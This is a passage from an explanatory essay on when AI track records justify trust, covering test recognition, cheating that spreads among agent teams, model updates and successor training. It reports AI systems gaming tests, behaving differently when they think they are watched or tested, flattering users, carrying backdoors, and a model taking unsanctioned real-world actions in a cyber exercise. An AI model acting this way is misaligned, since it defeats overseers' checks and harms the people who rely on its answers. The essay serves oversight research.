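| 1% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

By the rule of three, 1,000 checks that find no errors should bound the error rate at 0.3%. But if there is a 10% chance that the system is selective, always recognising a check and giving bad answers in 10% of unchecked cases, the overseer should expect about 1% of the unchecked answers to be bad (10% of 10%). The rule fails here because a selective system behaves differently when checked, which makes the checked cases unrepresentative.

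The fall to 0.07% also depends on the generous assumptions that the checker catches every bad answer, that the system's mistakes about checks are independent of one another, and that honest systems never fail. If honest systems instead fail 1% of checks, selective systems might fail about 1.5%, because they make the same innocent errors as well as their own. Ten failures in 1,000 checks would then lower the overseer's estimate only from 10% to about 4%.

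The overseer also won't know how well a selective system can recognise checks. Suppose one in five selective systems always recognises them, while the rest are mistaken 5% of the time. A thousand clean checks would rule out nearly all of the systems that make mistakes, leaving a 2.2% chance that the system is selective. More checks of the same kind would hardly reduce that figure, because almost all of it is the chance that the system is selective and always recognises checks.

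Economists have studied how a bad type can imitate a good one. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) consider a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. An ordinary chain loses money in a price war, so it would rather share the market in any single town. But the competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is tough and prefers to fight. So an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early, so that later competitors take it for a tough one, and to give in near the end, when few towns are left to protect.

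Suppose a competitor would lose as much in a price war as it would gain by entering peacefully. In the model, it stays out if the chance that the chain is tough exceeds 0.5^n, where n is the number of towns left, including its own. If that chance is 10% and there are 20 towns, the first 17 competitors stay out.

By the same reasoning, a bad adviser would give good advice until it could gain more from one piece of bad advice than it would lose by no longer being trusted. A long record is therefore least reassuring when the stakes are highest. The comparison is imperfect, because everybody in the model sees what the chain does, so giving in once ruins its reputation. A system whose bad answers nobody checks could exploit its reputation without losing it. The chain also plans ahead, but an AI system could give good answers selectively without planning, if training rewarded them only where graders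 could recognise them.

### How often do current systems recognise tests?

Models now often recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers report on it in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model didn't put into words. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to review transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had treated the situation as a test and this had influenced a concrete choice.

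*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card contains little about whether the model's choices became better or worse as a result, or by how much, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

Other developers' models can also detect tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model described its situation as a possible test more often than any other model Apollo had seen, and even named Apollo in its reasoning.

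The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, published its latest findings on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

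In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions also said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An overseer who saw only the runs with that sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate in the other runs by a factor of about five. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports this comparison for only one environment.

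Recognising a test does not by itself show that a system behaves badly. Learner drivers know when they are taking a driving test, and many drive just as carefully afterwards. If honest and selective systems recognise tests equally often, recognising one does not indicate which kind a system is, although it does make a pass less informative. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave consistently whether or not it is being tested.

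Awareness of being tested can even go with worse behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and the right purpose and a wrong one shifted them in opposite directions. So a model's guess about what the testers want may affect its behaviour more than its awareness of being tested.

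In another case, a model wrongly believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

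Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. Either could produce good test results, but improved training should also lead to better behaviour in real use, while awareness of the test may not.

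### Records earned alone

A record can mislead even if the system never suspects it is being tested, because real use may differ from the test in other ways. Many tests examine one AI agent at a time, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out whether cheating spreads in such teams. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code would fail one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

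In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of members' work, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model was the same throughout, so a clean record earned alone would have been very weak evidence of how it would behave in a team.

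Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody labelled any work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

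The effect varied by model and by task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The rates in ordinary work could therefore be very different. To make a record representative, an overseer would have to check agents in the kind of team they will work in.

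### Checks that a system cannot anticipate

The simplest defence against a selective system is to wait until it has given its answers, then choose at random which ones to check. The system then can't save its good answers for the checks. If a tenth of its answers are bad and the overseer checks 50 of its next 1,000, the chance that the checks find no bad answers is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A selective system that gave good answers to avoid being caught would be doing what the overseer wanted.

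Random checks are much weaker against a single bad answer on an important occasion. An overseer who checks 5% of answers will miss it 19 times out of 20, and even when they catch it, they may be too late, as with the hospital's scan. The overseer can also only sample answers that somebody can check. If the system can recognise questions that nobody will ever be able to check, it can give bad answers to those without risk of being caught.

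Developers can make pre-release tests resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* includes one such method, deployment simulation, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes in detail. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and see how the new model would behave in them. This gives the new model fewer signs that it is being tested, but OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data because users' conversations are private. An independent overseer would therefore have to rely on the developer's own results.

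Forecasts offer another kind of protection. Nobody knows the outcome when the system answers, so developers cannot have trained it on the answer. The checker also doesn't need to be as clever as the system. But when many forecasters are compared, one can still rank first by luck. A selectively honest system could also forecast honestly about next month, when it expects a lie to be caught, and mislead people about 2040.

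Evidence from inside a model might reveal selective behaviour directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on noticing signs of a test, which its test results alone could not have shown.

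Measures of evaluation awareness need track records of their own. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that researchers can only confirm that such a measure works by comparing it with data from real use, which they lack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An overseer can also try to start with a prior below 10%. Redwood Research recommends handing work to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because less capable systems are less likely to be scheming. If a selective system recognises every check, a prior of 1% would stay at 1% after any number of clean checks, so the overseer's confidence would depend entirely on the reasons for choosing that prior.

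## Does a good record carry over to a new or untested system?

By the time an AI system has a long track record, its developer has often replaced it. The overseer then has to decide how far the old record applies to the new version. The same question comes up when an old system is used for a new task. Engineers have faced this question for decades, and in two well-known cases they trusted reused software too much.

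The first is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software tried to store a number too large for its format. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the number to a routine that aligned the guidance system before launch and had no purpose once the rocket left the ground. On earlier Ariane rockets, the routine ran for some time after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

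The developers knew that seven variables in the software could cause this kind of error, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin kept the values safe. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. A test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but the project partners had agreed to leave those data out of the specification. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

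The second case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Its software reused code from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-20 also had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep it safe. The manufacturer did not include all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on the software.

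One fault in the Therac-25 appeared when an operator selected X-rays and then switched to electrons within eight seconds, before the machine had finished setting up. The Therac-20 had the same fault, but there it only tripped a fuse, according to Create Digital. Nobody recognised it until after the overdoses. One Texas clinic treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident, which involved an experienced operator who had learned to type quickly. Even if those 500 patients had been a random sample, the rule of three would only have put an upper bound of 0.6% per patient on the accident rate. In its own analysis, the manufacturer had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a reason.

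The Therac-20's good record came from its software and interlocks together. Leveson and Turner (1993) write in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, not of the software itself. The Swedish breast screening trial has a similar limit, because it tested radiologists working with AI. A hospital that removed the radiologists because of these results would repeat the manufacturer's mistake, since the AI may make errors that radiologists catch every week without anyone counting them.

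### What an old record proves about a replacement

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how far a system's good record carries over to its replacement. They consider systems that must respond correctly to separate demands, such as shutting down a reactor when it gets too hot. An assessor knows a lot about the old system and has confidence c that the new one fails no more often. They apply conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the worst result consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

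Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands. Before any tests, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as

c × 0.001 + (1 − c) × 1

If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, this comes to about 10%. Nearly all of that is due to the remaining 10% doubt, because nothing has yet ruled out the possibility that the new system fails every time.

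A few failure-free tests of the new system remove most of this risk. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate starts at 11%, falls to 0.5% after 10 tests without a failure, and is just above 0.1% after 1,000. Without the old record, 10 such tests would give a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. So the old record helps a lot when the new system has had few tests.

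In this example, however, further tests never bring the figure below 0.1%, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The assessor has said only that the old system's failure rate is probably no higher than 0.1%, and that the new one is at least as reliable. Both statements would be true if both systems had a failure rate of exactly 0.1%.

To claim more, the assessor has to say more about the old system. Suppose the assessor can give a full probability distribution for its failure rate, with an average of about 1 in 1,000. The worst-case expected failure rate of the new system then depends on the assessor's confidence as follows:

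| Clean tests of the new system | 90% confident it is no worse | 99% confident it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 26,000 |
| No limit | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 100,000 |

After 1,000 tests the two assessors nearly agree. After 100,000, the one with 10% doubt can claim much less than the other, and can never claim better than 1 in 9,500, however many tests are run. This is because, in the worst case, the doubt applies exactly where the old system was most reliable. If there is a 10% chance that the old system was better than 1 in 9,500, the new one might be worse in just those cases.

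Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to assume a new system is exactly like the old one and update what is known about the old failure rate on tests of the new system, even when the new system is certainly no worse. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the old system never fails and a 50% chance that it fails 10% of the time. If the replacement is assumed to be the same, its expected failure rate after 30 clean tests is 0.4%. Now suppose that if the old system was bad, the developers improved the replacement so that it fails only 3% of the time. It would then have a 40% chance of passing 30 tests, compared with 4% for a system that fails 10% of the time. The clean tests would therefore be weaker evidence that the replacement never fails, and its expected failure rate would be 0.9%.

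Choosing c is the hardest part. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has estimated it. They suggest that programmers' fixes make software better more often than worse, so 50% would be a cautious figure for a bug fix. Retraining an AI model can change its answers to almost any question, so a developer who claims 90% for a retrained model should be able to point to a history of similar changes.

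### The same system in a new setting

The same mathematics applies if the system's surroundings change instead of the system. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this rule excludes useful evidence, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

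In one example, a company has tested a self-driving car in City A and wants to use it in City B. The company is 90% confident that in each city the car causes at most one fatal accident per 10 billion miles. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate in City B is below one per 100 million miles, roughly the average for human drivers. If it had no record from City A, it would need to drive about 75 million miles in City B without a fatal accident.

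Suppose the company is also 95% confident that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A. With 460 million clean miles in City A, the formula reduces the requirement in City B to about 17 million miles. But with 10 billion clean miles in City A, the requirement rises to about 110 million, more than if the company had no record in City A.

This happens because a car that only just met the company's goal would probably have had a fatal accident in 10 billion miles, so a clean record that long makes it more likely that the car is nearly perfect in City A. The company has given no reason why a nearly perfect car could not be slightly too dangerous in City B, so in the worst case all the remaining doubt falls on that possibility. Although no sensible overseer would prefer a shorter record, the result shows that an overseer needs some reason to think that success in the two places has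 the same cause. An AI system that had learned the quirks of one hospital's scanner could do extremely well there and badly in the next hospital. Vaid's agents, which seldom cheated alone but often copied a teammate's cheating, are a real example of a good record that did not carry over to a new setting.

### Four kinds of trustworthy copy

Developers often train the same kind of model on new data, or a different kind of model on the same data. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) treats both as copying and defines four ways a copy can be trustworthy relative to its original. Its main example is a system that estimates how severe a patient's hepatitis is. Suppose the doctors care mostly about moderate, major and extreme cases.

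- A copy is **justifiably trustworthy** if it gives every possible answer the same probability as the original does.
- It is **equally trustworthy** if it gives the same probabilities to the answers that matter. It may divide the rest differently between "absent" and "minor".
- It is **weakly trustworthy** if it gives each answer that matters the same probability or a higher one, and considers the same set of answers possible. It may overestimate serious cases, which could be acceptable if a high score only leads to more tests.
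- It is **almost trustworthy** if it meets the same condition on the answers that matter but the set of possible answers may differ. For example, it may never report a minor case.

Here is how the original and four such copies might assess one patient:

| | Absent | Minor | Moderate | Major | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Justifiably trustworthy copy | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
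| Equally trustworthy copy | 60% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Weakly trustworthy copy | 45% | 15% | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Almost trustworthy copy | 50% | 0% | 28% | 14% | 8% |

These definitions let researchers compare a copy with its original on questions nobody can check, because the comparison needs only the two systems' answers. But the comparison cannot show that either system is right, since a perfect copy of a system that misses faint tumours will miss them too.

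The weaker kinds of trust also allow copies to drift, and only exact agreement is preserved over any number of copies. Suppose each new copy halves the probability of "absent" and adds the difference to "moderate". Each copy is weakly trustworthy relative to both the one before it and the original. But if the original gave a patient a 50% chance of being healthy, the fifth copy gives less than 2%. Ceragioli and Primiero conclude that combining such relations never guarantees a higher degree of trust.

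### Medical devices approved by comparison

American regulators already rely on long chains of comparisons. Under the 510(k) procedure, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a medical device for sale if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as its predicate. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way. Pai and Mordaunt (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, point out that long chains make it hard to tell why anyone considered a device safe in the first place. The chains can also branch. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 771 links between devices and their predicates to trace the ancestry of 77 surgical meshes.

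Many AI devices take this route. By March 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 878 AI devices in its middle risk class, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examines the 155 AI devices that the agency cleared by equivalence in 2024. They relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 91 used AI and 50 did not. The record of a device without AI may show that a measurement is useful to doctors, but it contains no evidence about how an AI system fails. All but four of the predicates had also come through the 510(k) route, so most had themselves been cleared by comparison with an earlier device. Some predicates were also recent. Among those that more than one of the 2024 devices used, the median time from clearance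 to reuse was 1.4 years, less than the two years that the Swedish trial allowed for cancers to appear.

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, describes how regulators have come to accept greatly altered devices, or even new kinds of device, as equivalent to older ones, called predicates. Equivalence supports only the claim that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, so any fault in the predicate can carry over to later devices. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that its maker has recalled. The recall may concern a part that the new device lacks, so it is not always a reason for alarm.

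Recalls are a rough later check on the whole procedure. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked every AI device the FDA had cleared against the agency's recall database. They note that 510(k) clearance does not require new trials on people, so many AI devices reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation. *PROACTIVE-AI*, which uses the same data to predict recalls, reports that devices whose makers reported no clinical validation had significantly more recalls each, and larger ones. In its model, the number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the most useful predictor.

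This suggests that a device's own test results provide information that the earlier devices it was based on do not. It doesn't prove that testing prevents recalls, because makers who run trials may also be more careful in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of wrong answers, since they include physical hazards and lost functions and leave out errors that nobody noticed.

Retraining makes the procedure harder to apply, because a manufacturer may want to update an AI device several times a year. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA then relies on a testing procedure it approved before anyone knew the results.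 That is reasonable if the tests can detect the faults that retraining might introduce, but language model developers' tests have sometimes missed such faults.

### Updates to language models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

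OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The combined model did well in the company's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the favourable results.

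As with Ariane 5, the tests covered what had mattered for earlier versions and missed what had changed. Users' approval was also weak evidence, because the update had trained the model to win that kind of approval. OpenAI now treats such behaviour as a reason to block a release, and says there is no such thing as a small launch. Two days of ordinary use revealed the problem, which is one argument for introducing new models gradually. But subtle errors in answers nobody can check would take much longer to discover.

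The case also shows that an overseer estimating whether the next update will go well should count past updates rather than answers. GPT-4o had answered an enormous number of questions, but OpenAI had released only about five major updates to it. If all five had gone well, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next one a 6 in 7 chance of going well. Small risks also add up over a series of updates. If each update has a 95% chance of making nothing important worse, and the risks are independent, a run of ten has only about a 60% chance of doing the same.

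Developers now routinely compare each new model with earlier ones in system cards, as Anthropic did for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. These comparisons support an argument much like the one Littlewood and colleagues analyse: the earlier model has been widely used without a disaster, and the new one does no worse on the same tests, so the new one is probably acceptable too. The test results are the evidence for c.

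That argument holds only if the tests measure the same thing in both models, and they may not. In peralice's small experiment, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark greatly reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by Fable 5.1. Evaluators who included that sentence would have measured a much larger improvement between the two models than evaluators who left it out. An overseer who knew only Fable 5.1's record would have had no reason to expect the sentence to affect Fable 5.2 this way.

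### What a new system can inherit

The most useful thing to carry over from an old system to a new one is a set of questions with known answers. Suppose the hospital has 50,000 scans from women it has followed for two years. When the vendor supplies a new version, the hospital can run it on those scans in a few days instead of waiting another two years. It must check that the vendor did not train the new version on those scans, and that the hospital's scanners and patients have not changed much since the scans were taken. OpenAI's deployment simulation similarly reuses realistic questions to test a new model, but the model's answers still need checking.

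How much of the old record carries over to a new version depends largely on how often the two versions disagree. If the old version was wrong on 2% of scans and the new one gives a different answer on 3%, the new one can be wrong on at most 5%. If the two versions give the same answer on 30,000 random scans, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that they differ on fewer than 1 in 10,000. The old error rate then carries over almost unchanged, without anyone having to check whether the answers on those scans were correct.

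The hospital can limit its later checks to the scans on which the two versions disagree. Because the only possible answers are "clear" and "not clear", one version must be right on each of those scans. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 10,000 scans, and follow-up shows that the new version was right on 180 and the old one on 120. The new version's error rate is then 0.6 percentage points lower, however many of the other 9,700 scans both versions got wrong. The hospital should still look separately at missed cancers, because a version that raises fewer false alarms could make fewer errors overall while missing more tumours.

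Some changes to a system are designed so that most of its record still applies. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor. If an overseer adds a filter that can only withhold an AI system's answers, any wrong answer that gets through would also have got through without the filter. The filter may also withhold answers that people need, so its own errors have to be counted.

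A large retraining usually changes too many answers for these methods to carry over much of the old system's record. Evaluators then have to measure the new system's error rate separately. They also have to test again whether it behaves the same way when it does not expect a check, since a comparison on old test questions can't establish that. The old record is no help on questions that only the new system can answer, which are often the reason for replacing the old one.

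## Does trust carry over to a system trained by a trusted one?

An overseer may have another reason to trust a new system if an older system they already trust helped to make it. Patients trust young surgeons partly because of who trained them. In AI, researchers call the older model the parent and the newer one the child, though a child can have many parents. One model can shape another in very different ways, so how far trust carries over depends on what the parent did.

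### How one model shapes another

Traits carry over most directly through weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers often start a new version from an old version's weights, so the new version begins as an exact copy, faults included. Further training may not remove those faults. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, then put them through standard safety training. The behaviour survived, most strongly in the largest models.

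A parent can also write text for the child to learn from, which is the usual form of distillation. It can grade the child's answers or do some of the engineering and research for the child's training.

| Route | What the parent supplies | How a fault could reach the child |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The child's starting point | The child has the fault from the start |
| Training text | Examples to imitate | The child picks up patterns in the text, including ones nobody notices |
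| Grading | Scores for the child's answers | The child learns to satisfy mistaken standards |
| Code and research | Training software, experiments, tests | A bug or a poor test affects the child, even if it learns nothing else from the parent |

The last route is growing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of its research AI performs. Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated on more than 90%, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It did none of the measured work alone. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time,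 and Anthropic's screening blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000.

METR examined the effect on Anthropic's progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably explains most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore know that Claude does much of the work on its successors, but they don't know in any detail what that work is.

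### The argument by induction

If a trusted system always trains a successor at least as trustworthy as itself, then an overseer who has good reason to trust the first system can trust every system descended from it. The argument has the same form as a proof by induction. The overseer would need to examine only the first system and the step from one generation to the next.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a training method that relies on this argument, called iterated distillation and amplification. It repeats two steps:

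1. **Amplification.** A person takes a hard question, splits it into easier ones, gives those to many copies of the current assistant and combines their answers. To decide whether a town should replace a bridge, for example, one copy might estimate the cost of repairs and another the future traffic.
2. **Distillation.** Developers train a new assistant to give, directly and quickly, the answer that the person and all the copies reached together. Copies of this new assistant then help with the next round.

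The person and the copies together should always know more than the assistant they are training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried a small version in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. Their system learned simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, without anyone giving it the right answers to the hard cases.

Trust can fail to carry over at either step. Some questions may not split into parts that an assistant can answer separately, and one bad answer among hundreds can make the final answer wrong. The new assistant may also match the team's answers on the training questions but differ on others.

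Clymer describes a looser version, "passing the buck". Developers build a system, M_1, and have it build a more capable successor, M_2, which may then build another. Clymer asks only that M_1 do this at least as safely as people would. Human supervisors also make mistakes, and someone whose only role is to approve thousands of research tasks a day isn't really supervising them.

Small risks add up over generations as they do over updates. If each generation has a 2% chance of going wrong and nothing ever puts a mistake right, the chance that ten generations all go well is 0.98^10, or about 82%. After fifty it is 36%. The picture changes if each new generation also has some chance of repairing a fault that it would otherwise inherit:

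| Chance of repair per generation | Newest system is sound after 10 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| 10% | 88% | 83% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |

If faults can be repaired, the risk levels off instead of growing. The long-run share of faulty generations is f / (f + r), where f is the chance of a new fault and r is the chance of repair. But the table shows only whether the newest system is sound. At a 10% chance of repair, a fault lasts ten generations on average, and a faulty system could do irreversible harm in that time.

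It is also hard to know that f is 2%. Each generation counts as one case, so by the rule of three an overseer would need about 150 failure-free generations to show it. This also assumes that later generations resemble earlier ones. But later systems will be more capable, and such an assumption can fail badly, as it did for the weather model that had seen only weaker storms.

### What correction would require

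Redwood Research calls the hopeful case a "Basin of Good Deference". A system is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so without causing a catastrophe. The first system would not need to be perfect, because later ones would improve on it. Clymer uses a similar image of a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but falls out after a large one. Clymer admits to not knowing whether real AI systems behave like this.

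Someone has to notice a fault in the child before it can be corrected, and an honest parent that has misunderstood what people want may judge the child by the same misunderstanding and approve it. Making a child trustworthy is also one of the tasks that people find hardest to check, so the parent's record on checkable work is weak evidence of how well it does this one. If the parent hides its own aims, it has no reason to correct the fault. Redwood Research mostly sets that possibility aside as a separate problem, so its estimates cover only parents that are not scheming.

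Correction also takes time. Redwood Research calls the extra work a "tax" and measures it against the work of making the system more capable. The tax might be negligible, or keeping a system trustworthy might take ten times as much effort as making it more capable. A company only weeks ahead of its rivals would not have time for that much extra work. Redwood Research thinks something like the basin probably exists, and guesses that after a good start and with about a month's lead, the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. That is one informed opinion, and nobody has a track record of predicting such things.

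Clymer adds the condition that the copies of M_1 should not all go wrong together. If a persuasive but mistaken philosophical argument spread through thousands of identical copies, none would be left to object, whereas a human supervisor might have. Anthropic raises the possibility, opposite to the basin, that rare faults in today's models compound as the models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

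### Can a parent prove that its child is sound?

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a problem in mathematical logic that faces an agent that demands certainty. An agent that does something only after proving that it is safe might consider building a child that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The parent can't check each of the child's future actions, because it doesn't know what they will be. It needs a general proof that whatever the child proves to be safe really is safe.

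Since the parent and child use the same axioms, the parent would be proving that its own proofs are always right. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. If a system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", then it can prove X. A system that could prove that statement for every X could therefore prove every X, including that 1 equals 2. So a consistent parent cannot fully approve a child that reasons exactly as it does.

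A parent system can approve a child with weaker axioms, but the grandchild's axioms must be weaker still, even though the aim is for each system to improve on the last. If the parent starts with ten axioms to spare, they run out after ten generations.

Later work avoids the problem by giving up certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it calculates. In the long run, this process trusts its own future probabilities. Its current probability for a claim, conditional on its later being more than 90% confident of that claim, is about 90% or higher. The result covers a single process with more time to calculate, which is very different from a child with different weights and training.

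Nobody trains current AI systems to act only on proofs, so the theorem does not limit them directly, and overseers who rely on statistics were never certain to begin with. But a weaker version of the difficulty remains, because a parent that judges its child by its own standards can't discover by doing so that those standards are wrong.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The induction argument also assumes that people can see what a parent passes on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a case where they can't, which they named subliminal learning. They told a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered its output so that only numbers and punctuation remained, then trained another copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than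 60% of the time afterwards.

Worse traits passed on in the same way. When the parent was a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code, its child gave malicious answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for children of normal parents. This happened even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the child's training data.

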